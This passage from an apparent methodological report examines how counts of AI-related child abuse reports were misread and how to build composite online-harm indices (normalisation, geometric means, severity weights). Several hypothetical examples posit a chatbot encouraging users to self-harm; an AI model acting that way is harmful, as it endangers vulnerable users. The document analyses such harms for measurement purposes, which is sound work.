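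Lawmakers read the number the same way. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cited it as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". The bill would encourage AI developers to scan their training data for known abuse material and report what they find, as Amazon was doing. If the bill worked, it would therefore increase the count that the senators had cited as evidence of a growing problem.

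NCMEC did not correct this reading in September, when it published *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025). In the post, NCMEC gave totals of 6,835 AI-related reports for the first half of 2024 and 440,419 for the first half of 2025. It did not break these totals down or explain why the second was lower than the 485,000 in the press. An NCMEC official said the post's statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

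Bloomberg published its investigation in January 2026, and The Star reprinted it as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon's tool had compared training data with a database of known abuse images, and a high percentage of the matches were false.

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day, asking it to correct the public misunderstanding and redesign the form. NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year upgrade to allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still decide what to put in them. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, the digital fingerprints that identify known images. NCMEC had known for at least a year that the checkbox was ambiguous, but it said it had learned only the week before about the false positives, which made up most of Amazon's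 matches. It remains unclear whether NCMEC never asked Amazon about the matches or asked and got no answer.

The correction may have gone too far. Pfefferkorn concluded there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material, partly because the CyberTipline's director had told Bloomberg that other companies' AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes". But subtracting Amazon's 380,000 reports from the 485,000 leaves 105,000 in six months, more than in all of 2024. NCMEC later put the non-Amazon total for the full year at over 400,000.

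*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a research paper from July 2026, still uses the old reading after the correction, citing more than 440,000 reports "of AI-generated material". It compares them with 7,000 reports in "2023-2024", although the 7,000 covers only the first half of 2024.

### Five numbers for one problem

NCMEC published its first breakdown of the 1.5 million reports in March 2026, in *The Work Never Stops*. That breakdown and NCMEC's later figures give five numbers that someone could quote as the scale of the problem.

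| Quantity | Number | What it can stand for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reports marked as AI-related, 2025 | 1.5 million | How often reporters indicated a link to AI |
| The same without Amazon's training-data reports | Over 400,000 | Reports with some link to AI, often an unknown one |
| Reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate material, 2025 | Over 182,000 | Misuse that companies detected, including failed attempts |
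| Files that NCMEC staff classified as AI-generated, 2023–2025 | Over 158,000 | AI-generated files that reached NCMEC and that staff recognised |
| Identified victims of AI-generated material since 2023 | Over 275 | A minimum number of children harmed |

The 182,000 reports fall into three categories. About 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material, and another 30,000 concerned users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt. The remaining 145,000, or 80%, concerned users who used an AI tool on an abuse file without a text prompt. Uploading such a file is serious in itself, but without a prompt it may be hard to tell what the user wanted the tool to do. The category also doesn't show whether the tool produced anything.

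Nobody outside the reporting companies knows what AI had to do with about half of the 400,000 reports that didn't come from Amazon. The March breakdown and an early version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page both put 133,000 reports in this unclear category. The categories then added up to about 330,000, roughly 70,000 short of the total. A later version of NCMEC's page raised the unclear category to more than 200,000, which brings the sum to about 400,000.

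The 158,000 figure comes closest to a count of AI-generated material, because trained staff looked for signs of AI. Over the same three years, companies labelled just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, or 7% as many. Companies therefore left most of the AI-generated files unlabelled. In addition, most of the reports that carried the checkbox weren't about AI-generated material. The staff count also depends on how many files people review and how well they can recognise the output of new image generators.

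The number of victims is the only one of the five that counts people. It includes only identified children, so it is far too low to be an estimate of all victims, and it could rise because investigators got better at identifying them. Dividing the 158,000 files by this number wouldn't give the number of files per victim, since many of the files may depict unidentified children or no real child.

### The 8,411% rise

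In November 2026 Childlight, a child safety institute, displayed an "8,411%" rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally" on the front page of its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. The figure follows from two rounded CyberTipline totals:

$$\frac{400{,}000 - 4{,}700}{4{,}700} = 84.11$$

NCMEC gives the first total only as "more than 400,000", so 8,411% is more precise than the data allow. The label is a bigger problem, because the 400,000 includes failed attempts, chats, material found in training data and 200,000 unexplained cases. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) was more accurate than Childlight's front page, since "AI-linked" is roughly what the checkbox records. "Globally" is defensible, even though the hotline is American, because 77% of all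 its reports in 2025 concerned uploads from outside the US.

Childlight warns that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated material, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Childlight also discusses Amazon's 1.1 million reports separately and avoids the worst error by using the 400,000 figure.

The counts for earlier years may need the same correction. When NCMEC replaced 1.5 million with "more than 400,000" for 2025 on its page, it left 67,000 for 2024 and 4,700 for 2023 unchanged. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them were marked as AI-related, the corrected total for 2024 would be about 36,000, and the rise to 2025 would be about elevenfold instead of sixfold. Correcting only the latest year may therefore understate recent growth.

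Amazon's scans are unlikely to have affected the 2023 count, because the company set up the channel in 2024. But companies had no standard way to flag files as AI-generated until October 2023, when NCMEC added the option, so some of the rise since then must come from companies learning to use it. The 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated material would be a better starting point for a trend, but NCMEC has not published the same category for earlier years.

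### When analysts check every item

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, avoids the checkbox problem because its own analysts assess the material. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 that analysts judged to be realistic depictions of abuse. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together. If both use the same definition, the count was about 7,000 in 2024 and rose by about 15% in 2025.

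That is hard to reconcile with the headline of *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026). The 260-fold rise probably refers only to videos, of which the IWF found two in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. A rise from such a small base shows that AI videos had begun to appear in large numbers, but it is a poor measure of how much the whole problem grew.

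*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was 2.8 times as high. But 2025 may have been a low year for images. If videos made up most of the difference between the 8,029 items and the 4,512 images, and there were hardly any videos in 2024, images fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025.

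The definition behind these counts is fairly stable, but the share of images detected can vary. Analysts who search for longer, or who receive a tip about one large forum, will find more images even if the supply hasn't changed. Publishing the hours spent searching, or revisiting a fixed set of sites every quarter, would make the trend much easier to interpret.

### What a new legal duty does to a series

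Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, before the REPORT Act required them, and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC calls the newer figures a more realistic reflection of how many children are trafficked online. That is plausible, but the new requirement also made the counts less comparable, so the twelvefold rise can't be read as growth in trafficking.

The law took effect in May 2024, and NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* compares the two halves of that year. Trafficking referrals rose by about 260%, with increases in 31 of the 32 jurisdictions with enough cases to compare. The rise was 22% in the United States and 7,900% in Vietnam. Referrals for online enticement, which the law also covered, fell by about 9%, but enticement reports then reached 518,720 in the first half of 2025, up from 292,951 a year earlier. The law's effect seems to differ by category,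 country and time since the change, so an analyst can't correct for it with one multiplier.

### Checks that would have caught the break

The quickest check is to recalculate the trend without the largest reporter. In July 2025, the published figures implied that AI-related reports were arriving at about 14 times the 2024 rate. Without Amazon's 380,000 reports, the rate was between three and six times that of 2024, depending on how many of Amazon's 2024 reports were marked as AI-related. Reports from Amazon's AI division had risen from 84 a day to more than 2,000, which was reason enough to ask what they contained before publishing the total.

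NCMEC could also have compared the checkbox with the number of files that companies labelled as AI-generated. In the second half of 2024, it received about 60,000 AI-related reports, but companies labelled only about 2,200 files as AI-generated in referrals to the nine countries with more than 50 such files each. Even if every other jurisdiction had just under 50, the total would be about 13,000. The file counts exclude reports that NCMEC couldn't refer to a particular jurisdiction, so they need not match the number of reports, but a gap this large suggests that many of the reports concerned something other than AI-generated files.

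Reading a small random sample would have exposed both of Amazon's problems. NCMEC would have seen that the reports contained no files or hashes. Only Amazon could have found the false positives this way. A reviewer who opened 100 randomly chosen matches would most likely have found no abuse material, which would have been enough to conclude that at most about 3% of the matches were real.

A better form would ask what role AI played, with separate options for generated material, attempts, uploads and training data. NCMEC is right that companies could still leave out the details. It could publish the number of reports with no stated role separately, so that a million such reports from one company would not change the other counts.

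Whoever revises a series should apply the same rule to every year and keep the old values visible. The later version of NCMEC's page no longer mentions Amazon. Someone who copied the 2025 total before and after the revision would have two figures for the same year, 1.5 million and 400,000, and would find no explanation for the difference on the new page.

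## Putting signals on one scale and combining them

A better CyberTipline form would make each count easier to interpret, but anyone building an index would still have to combine counts in different units. The choice of unit can determine whether the index rises or falls. In the two-quarter example, the plain average of views and user reports fell from 500,250 to 400,500. If the analyst records views in millions, the average instead rises from 250.5 to 500.4. Builders therefore normalise signals (put them on a common scale) before combining them.

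Signals that already share a unit may not need normalisation. The OECD handbook mentions an index of business technology in which every indicator was a percentage of firms, so rescaling would only have thrown information away. Harmful views per million for several kinds of content also share a unit.

### Five ways to rescale a signal

In these formulas, $x_{it}$ is the signal on platform $i$ in period $t$, and the minimum, maximum, mean $\bar{x}_t$ and standard deviation $s_t$ are taken across platforms.

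| Method | Formula | What the result expresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Min-max | $(x_{it} - \min_t) / (\max_t - \min_t)$ | Position between the lowest and highest platform |
| Z-score | $(x_{it} - \bar{x}_t) / s_t$ | Distance from the mean in standard deviations |
| Rank | Place of $x_{it}$ in the sorted list | Order only |
| Logarithm | $\log x_{it}$ | Equal steps for equal percentage changes |
| Ratio to a base period | $x_{it} / x_{i0}$ | Change since the base period |

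View counts are usually heavy-tailed, meaning that a few posts or platforms account for most of the total. Suppose five platforms have these numbers of deepfake views:

| Platform | Views | Min-max | Z-score | Rank | Logarithm (base 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1,000 | 0 | −0.51 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Q | 2,000 | 0.001 | −0.50 | 4 | 3.3 |
| R | 4,000 | 0.003 | −0.50 | 3 | 3.6 |
| S | 8,000 | 0.007 | −0.49 | 2 | 3.9 |
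| T | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 6.0 |

Platform S has eight times as many deepfake views as P, but min-max scaling and z-scores make the two look almost identical. T's scores under both methods would stay the same if its views rose to 100 million, because its min-max score is already 1 and no z-score can exceed 2 with five platforms.

One remedy is to trim extreme values. The OECD handbook describes an environmental index whose builders moved every value outside the 2.5th to 97.5th percentile range to the nearer limit. This can work for a long list of countries, but T is a fifth of the data here. It also has more than 98% of the deepfake views, so trimming it would remove most of what the index is supposed to measure.

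Logarithms handle the tail better, since each doubling adds 0.3. But a doubling on P, which adds 1,000 views, then counts the same as a doubling on T, which adds a million. That is reasonable for comparing growth rates but misleading for measuring the amount of harm.

Suppose a sixth platform with 10 million views joins. T's count hasn't changed, but its min-max score falls from 1 to 0.10 and its z-score from 2.00 to −0.23, so T goes from far above average to below average. The logarithm of T's count and the ratio of that count to T's base period stay the same. The new platform has no base period, so the analyst can't calculate a ratio for it yet.

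A builder can prevent such jumps by taking the minimum and maximum from a fixed reference period, though later scores may then go above 1. The builder could instead recalculate the minimum and maximum over all periods whenever new data arrive, but this changes published figures.

With ranks, T only drops from first to second, but averaging ranks can reverse the order of the remaining items when one is removed. In one of the OECD handbook's examples, seven indicators rank four countries, and each country gets three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Countries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* score 13, 12, 11 and 6. If *d* drops out and the others get two points for a first place and one for a second, *a*, *b* and *c* score 6, 7 and 8, so their order reverses even though none of their data changed.

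Ratios to a base period fail when the base is close to zero. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos, for example, went from two to 1,286 in a year, a ratio of 643. One more video in the first period would have cut the ratio to 429. Averaging the ratio of 643 with those of three signals that didn't change, which each have a ratio of 1, gives an index of 161.5. If the base value is zero or missing, the ratio can't be calculated.

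### Which averages survive a change of units

Whether an average is meaningful depends on which features of the numbers reflect the thing being measured and which are conventions. Measurement theorists distinguish three main kinds of numerical scale.

| Scale | What carries information | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Order | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Moderators' ratings of low, medium and high severity |
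| Interval | Order and differences | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Views, victims, money lost |

A moderator could code low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 10 without changing the order, so averages of such codes depend on an arbitrary choice. With interval scales, the choice of unit can have a subtler effect on averages. The OECD handbook averages temperature and humidity for two countries in two years, after dividing each by the leading country's value. Between the two years, one country's score rises very slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius but falls very slightly if they are in Fahrenheit.

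Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, applied social choice theory to find out which indices avoid this. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, surveys the results. An index $I$ is "meaningful" in their technical sense if no legitimate change of units $\Phi$ alters which of two situations it ranks higher:

$$I(X^1) \geq I(X^2) \iff I(\Phi(X^1)) \geq I(\Phi(X^2))$$

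Here $X^1$ and $X^2$ are lists of all the signals in two periods. The index must also be continuous, and it must rise whenever one signal rises and the others stay the same. The formulas that qualify depend on the signals:

| Signals | Legitimate changes of units | Indices that keep their ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio scale, unrelated units | Multiply each signal by its own number | Weighted geometric mean |
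| Ratio scale, one common unit | Multiply all signals by the same number | Many, including arithmetic and geometric means |
| Interval scale, common unit but separate zeros | Multiply all by the same number, shift each separately | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Interval scale, unrelated units | Multiply and shift each signal separately | None that uses more than one signal |

The result for the geometric mean is easy to check. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the index is

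$$G = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}$$

Multiplying each signal by its own constant $a_i$ multiplies $G$ by $\prod_i a_i^{w_i}$. That factor is the same in every period, so the ranking of periods can't change. This holds only if every value is above zero.

Welsch illustrates the difference with Dutch pollution data from 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two fell from 258 to 255. But scientists can also express phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen with the same effect on water and soil, which is ten times as much. With that measure, the arithmetic mean rose from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean fell by about 1.8% with either measure.

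Mixing different kinds of scale is worse. Welsch notes that some water quality indices combine temperature, which has an arbitrary zero, with quantities of pollutants, for which zero means none. Such an index is meaningful only if it ignores one of the two. A harm index would have the same defect if it averaged a count of victims with a safety test score whose zero and unit were both arbitrary.

Normalising the signals first, as z-scores or ratios, removes their arbitrary units but introduces constants that may be just as arbitrary. Welsch points out that means, standard deviations and extremes shift when new observations arrive, and that fixed reference values are a matter of choice.

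### Averaging ratios forwards and backwards

The base period is one of these arbitrary constants. Suppose one signal doubles between two periods and another halves. With the first period as the base, the average ratio is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, so harm appears to have risen by 25%. With the second period as the base, the first period's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so harm appears to have been 25% higher in the first period.

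This average fails the time-reversal test, which requires that the index from the first period to the second, multiplied by the index from the second to the first, equal 1. Here the product is 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. The geometric mean passes because √(2 × 0.5) = 1 in both directions.

In the deepfake example, if removals count as harm, the geometric mean of the four ratios is

$$(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 2 \times 3)^{1/4} = 1.40$$

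and if they count as protection, it is

$$\left(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} = 0.81$$

The arithmetic mean gives a different change depending on which quarter is the base.

| Estimated harm in the second quarter, relative to the first | Removals as harm | Removals as protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean, first quarter as base | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| Arithmetic mean, second quarter as base | 1.20 | 0.67 |
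| Geometric mean, either base | 1.40 | 0.81 |

The analyst who counted removals as harm could therefore have reported a rise of either 65% or 20% from the same data. A geometric mean removes this ambiguity, but it can't correct for the easier report button or determine whether removals belong in the index.

The geometric mean has another advantage for reflective indicators. In the count model used to test measurement invariance, each signal's logarithm is the logarithm of harm plus an intercept. Averaging logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of the geometric mean. If the loadings are 1 and the intercepts haven't changed, the geometric mean of the ratios therefore estimates the change in harm directly.

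Zeros are the main practical obstacle. If one signal is zero, the geometric mean is zero however high the others are, and the logarithm of that signal is undefined. A common fix is to add a small constant to every value, but the result then depends on the constant. If a count goes from 0 to 9, adding 1 to both values gives a tenfold rise, while adding 0.1 gives a 91-fold rise. Adding a constant also shifts the scale's natural zero, which invalidates the argument for using a geometric mean. It is usually better to merge short periods until the zeros disappear, or to fit the count model, which can handle observed zeros because it works with expected counts.

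### How far one signal can offset another

Every average contains exchange rates between its signals, whether or not the builder has thought about them. Compensability depends on this rate:

$$-\frac{dx_2}{dx_1} = \frac{\partial I / \partial x_1}{\partial I / \partial x_2}$$

It is the amount by which signal 2 must fall to keep the index constant when signal 1 rises by one unit. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. For a weighted arithmetic mean it is always $w_1/w_2$. For a weighted geometric mean it is

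$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} \cdot \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

so it changes with the levels of the two signals.

The best-known dispute about these rates concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and income. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990, and small changes in it still attract attention. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that human development is losing momentum, citing a rise of just 0.001 in the global index in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020.

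UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how to calculate the Human Development Index. UNDP puts each component on a scale from 0 to 1 using fixed "goalposts", such as 20 and 85 years for life expectancy. Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years gives (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. Its education index is 0.396, and its income index, which uses the logarithm of income between $100 and $75,000 per person, is 0.550. The geometric mean of the three is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean would be 0.525.

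Because the HDI's goalposts are fixed, adding a country doesn't change any other country's score, but real values can exceed the goalposts. Nine countries had incomes per person above the $75,000 maximum in 2023, and further income adds nothing to their HDI. A harm index would have no obvious maximum to use as a goalpost.

In 2010, UNDP changed the HDI from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. Rodríguez, who was head of research for the report, explains why in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the old formula, the value of better health didn't depend on how healthy a country already was, so a country that had just suffered an HIV epidemic would have had no more reason to put health first than before the epidemic. With a geometric mean, an improvement counts for more where the starting level is low.

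The new formula had a side effect, which Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, pointed out. Combining life expectancy with income puts an implicit price on a year of life. With today's goalposts, if $Y$ is income per person and $L$ is life expectancy, the price is

$$\frac{Y(\ln Y - \ln 100)}{L - 20}$$

For Benin this comes to about $340, compared with about $390 under an arithmetic mean. But as income approaches the $100 minimum, the term in brackets approaches zero, and so does the price. In an imaginary country with an income of $120 and a life expectancy of 50, a year of life would be worth 73 cents, compared with about $12 under an arithmetic mean.

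Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, found real cases almost as extreme. The 2010 HDI valued a year of life expectancy at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the highest income was only 460 times the lowest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would raise the country's HDI. Ravallion also thought the index valued schooling unreasonably highly, at many times its economic return.

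Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures capabilities, the conditions people have for developing meaningful lives, and not the value of a life. Extra income adds a great deal to capabilities where people lack food and shelter and almost nothing where they are rich, so in a rich country it takes far more income to match an extra year of life. Rodríguez added that the new formula made little difference overall. Sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

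Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, objected that Rodríguez called the trade-offs irrelevant while criticising the old index for its constant trade-offs. The objection is fair, because if bad trade-offs were reason enough to abandon the old formula, critics may judge the new one by its trade-offs too. The small change in Africa's score shows that the averages were robust, but it doesn't show that 52 cents is a sensible price for a year of life.

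Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Ravallion's preferred formula produces more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings, and showed how to build an index without the assumptions that cause either problem. A builder should therefore check both the rankings and the trade-offs at the extremes of the data, since an index can be acceptable on one but not the other.

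### Why harm reverses the usual advice

*Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists reasons to prefer a geometric mean, including that it penalises inequality among the indicators. This is an advantage when high values are good. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean is 2.14 for the first and 6 for the second, because one excellent score does less to offset three poor ones.

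When high values are bad, the geometric mean hides the worst problem. If the numbers were amounts of four types of harm, the country with one severe harm would look much safer than the country with four moderate ones. If any type of harm fell to zero, the whole index would fall to zero.

The exchange rates are also hard to defend. Suppose 10,000 people lose money to voice-clone fraud in a year and ten people die after a chatbot encourages self-harm. In a geometric mean with equal weights, 10,000 more fraud victims would offset five fewer deaths, because the first count doubles and the second halves. If there had been 1,000 deaths, the same rise in fraud would offset 500 fewer deaths, and nothing about fraud or death justifies that change in the rate.

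A weighted sum is therefore usually better for a total made of formative indicators, if the indicators have a common unit. Welsch's phosphorus and nitrogen have one because scientists know how much each contributes to the same damage. Harms to people have no such physical conversion, so whoever builds the measure must choose severity weights, which determine how much one type of harm event counts relative to another.

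With a common unit, the builder can also make concentrated harm count for more. If the trade-off between any two signals must not depend on the others, Ebert and Welsch's conditions leave a family of averages:

$$\left(\sum_i w_i x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. With $p = 2$ and equal weights, the harms of 21, 1, 1 and 1 average 10.5, while four harms of 6 still average 6. Whether concentrated harm is worse is an ethical judgement, and the builder should state that judgement before choosing $p$.

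### Ranking without exchange rates

Some builders may not accept any exchange rate between, for instance, spam and child abuse images. Non-compensatory methods don't need an exchange rate because they use only how the platforms rank on each signal. The OECD handbook's version has two stages.

In the first, the analyst compares every pair of platforms. Platform $j$'s score against platform $k$ is the total weight of the signals on which $j$ does better, plus half the weight of any ties:

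$$e_{jk} = \sum_{q:\, j \text{ better}} w_q + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{q:\, \text{tied}} w_q$$

In the second stage, the analyst lists every possible ranking and, for each one, adds up the pairwise scores that agree with it. The analyst then chooses the ranking with the highest total.

This second stage is necessary because pairwise results can form a cycle. In an example the handbook takes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, 60 indicators rank three countries. Country *a* beats *b* by 33 to 27, *b* beats *c* by 42 to 18, and *c* beats *a* by 35 to 25. The order *b*, *c*, *a* wins because it has the most support (42 + 35 + 27 = 104), even though *a* beats *b*.

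The method has three advantages: it needs no normalisation, it can combine counts with verbal ratings, and its weights express how important each signal is. The weights in an arithmetic or geometric mean instead set exchange rates between signals.

But giving each signal one vote discards the size of every difference. In the two-quarter example, the 20% fall in views counts as much as the tripling of removals. Views and shares also get a vote each, although they overlap. If removals count as harm, views and shares tie with user reports and removals, but if removals count as protection, the vote is three to one that harm fell.

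Comparisons over time can also contradict one another. Welsch gives a hypothetical example with three pollutants:

| Period | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rose between periods 1 and 2, and two rose between periods 2 and 3, so a majority vote shows pollution worsening both times. But two of the three were lower in period 3 than in period 1, so a majority vote comparing those two periods shows an improvement. An analyst who applied this rule every quarter could report two consecutive rises in harm and then find that harm was lower than at the start.

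Computing time is another drawback. Ten platforms have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so longer lists need special algorithms. Adding or removing a platform can also change the order of the others, although according to the handbook this happens less often than when platforms get points for their ranks.

The choice between these methods can change a ranking substantially. The OECD handbook ranked 23 countries on technological achievement, using equal weights with each method. South Korea came fifth with an arithmetic mean, ninth with the non-compensatory method and sixteenth with a geometric mean. It had one of the highest patent scores but scored 4.8 on the internet indicator, compared with Finland's 200.2. Its patent score made up for this under the arithmetic mean but mostly did not under the geometric mean.

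For harm, a majority vote may also fail to provide the protection the builder wanted when rejecting exchange rates. If spam and clickbait decline while child abuse images increase, the vote will show an improvement unless the signal for abuse images has at least half the total weight. If it has more than half, it alone determines the result of every comparison. A builder who thinks no improvement elsewhere can make up for a rise in abuse images should report that signal separately.

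### When every service improves and the total gets worse

Adding up counts that share a unit can also mislead. Suppose two services each publish their harmful views per million total views. Both rates fall by a fifth, but many users move from service A to service B.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service A, total views | 900 million | 500 million |
| Service A, harmful views per million | 10 | 8 |
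| Service A, harmful views | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Service B, total views | 100 million | 500 million |
| Service B, harmful views per million | 50 | 40 |
| Service B, harmful views | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Both services, harmful views per million | 14 | 24 |

The pooled rate rises by 71% even though each service became safer, because half of all views are now on the more harmful service, up from a tenth. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

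To remove the effect of the move, an analyst can hold each service's share of exposure constant:

$$R_t = \sum_g s_g r_{gt}$$

Here $r_{gt}$ is the rate on service $g$ in period $t$, and $s_g$ is its fixed share of total views. With the first quarter's shares, the rate falls from 14 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 11.2. With the second quarter's shares, it falls from 30 to 24. Both falls are 20%. The pooled change of 24 / 14 = 1.71 is therefore the product of 0.8 for safer services and 2.14 for the shift in views to service B.

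The two sets of shares give the same result here only because both rates fell by the same proportion. If service B's rate had risen from 50 to 55, using the first quarter's shares would give a fall of 9%, and using the second quarter's would give a rise of 5%. The builder should therefore choose the shares before seeing the results, or publish both versions.

The pooled rate and the fixed-share rate are both correct. The pooled rate describes what people saw, which was harmful content 24,000 times instead of 14,000, so a charity planning support for victims would want this rate. A regulator judging the companies' safety work would want the fixed-share rate, because it describes how safe the services would have been if people had kept using them in the same proportions.

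Fixed shares can also hide harm that safety work moves elsewhere. Stricter moderation on service A might drive people who share deepfakes to service B, as may have happened between forums after MrDeepfakes closed. That move could be part of the policy's effect, but an index that held the shares constant would count A's improvement and leave out the extra views on B.

The same reversal can occur inside one company's figures. A platform's prevalence combines languages, countries and formats, so it can rise because more people watch short videos, even if every format has become safer. Outsiders can separate changes in what people watch from changes in safety only if the company publishes both the rate and the number of views for each language, country and format.

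## Deciding how much each harm should count

A total that covers several kinds of harm needs a severity weight for each one. Suppose an index gives each fraud victim a weight of 1 and each victim of a sexual deepfake a weight of 50. The index then stays the same if there are 50 more fraud victims and one fewer deepfake victim. Weights that set this kind of trade-off rarely match each signal's share of the variation in the index, but people also read them that way and expect a signal with half the total weight to account for half of the variation.

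### Trade-offs and influence

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a signal's influence, which they call its importance, by asking how much less the index would vary if that signal stayed fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{V(E[y \mid x_i])}{V(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the index, $E[y \mid x_i]$ is its average among platforms with the same value of signal $x_i$, and $V$ is the variance across platforms. If that average changes linearly with the signal, $S_i$ is the square of the correlation between the index and the signal.

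An index might average fraud losses, deepfake views and deepfake shares across many platforms, with equal weights. The numbers below adapt an example from Paruolo and colleagues, in which a dean rates academics on publications, teaching and administration.

| Situation | Importance of fraud | Importance of views | Importance of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correlation, fraud has seven times the variance of the others | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
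| No correlation, equal variances | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Equal variances, views and shares correlate at 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

(For the two less variable signals in the first row, Paruolo and colleagues print 0.016, but their own formula gives 0.11.)

Converting the signals to z-scores fixes the problem in the first row, since every signal then has the same variance. It doesn't remove the correlation in the last row, where views and shares are each almost three times as important as fraud. The three values in that row add up to more than 1 because holding views constant also removes much of the variation in shares.

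In published indices, a component's weight can have almost no effect on its importance, meaning the share of the index's variance that would be removed by holding that component constant. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 1/9 and income a weight of 1/3, but their importance was 0.81 and 0.84. All four of its components ranked countries in much the same way, so Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". When components are negatively correlated, equal weights can produce very unequal importance. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components a weight of 2/7 each, but holding one constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, and holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth.

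Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, offer a formula that makes influence match the builder's intentions:

$$w \propto R^{-1}t$$

$R$ is the table of correlations between the standardised signals, and $t$ lists the square roots of the intended importance values. Giving all three signals equal influence in the last row would require weights of 0.46 for fraud and 0.27 each for views and shares.

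The formula gives correlated signals less weight. This makes sense if the signals are reflective indicators, because it stops two overlapping signals from dominating the result. It is a mistake when adding up separate harms. Suppose deepfake abuse and chatbot-encouraged self-harm correlate at 0.7 because both are common on platforms with many teenagers, and neither correlates with fraud. The formula would cut the weight of both by about 40% relative to fraud, even though neither is any less harmful.

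The formula can produce negative weights. If fraud correlates at 0.7 with each of the other two harms, and those two correlate at only 0.2 with each other, giving all three equal influence requires weights of −0.5 for fraud and 0.75 for each of the others. More fraud would then lower the harm index. Paruolo and colleagues ran a similar calculation on five indices and found that four would need at least one negative weight to give their components the stated importance. Anyone building a harm index should therefore choose weights to express trade-offs between harms, and publish the importance values separately so that readers can see which signals influence the result most.

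### Weights that look neutral

Equal weights also set trade-offs between harms. In a plain count of crimes, a murder counts the same as a theft from a shop. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, by Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, gives British figures for 2012/13 of 551 murders and 308,325 recorded cases of shoplifting. A 1% rise in shoplifting would have added about 3,080 crimes to the count, more than five times as many as eliminating murder would have removed.

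Equal weights on z-scores set a different trade-off, which depends on how much each signal varies. If the standard deviation across platforms is two for deaths and 4,000 for fraud victims, one death counts as much as 2,000 fraud victims. If adding a platform with a lot of fraud doubles the standard deviation for fraud victims, one death counts as much as 4,000 of them.

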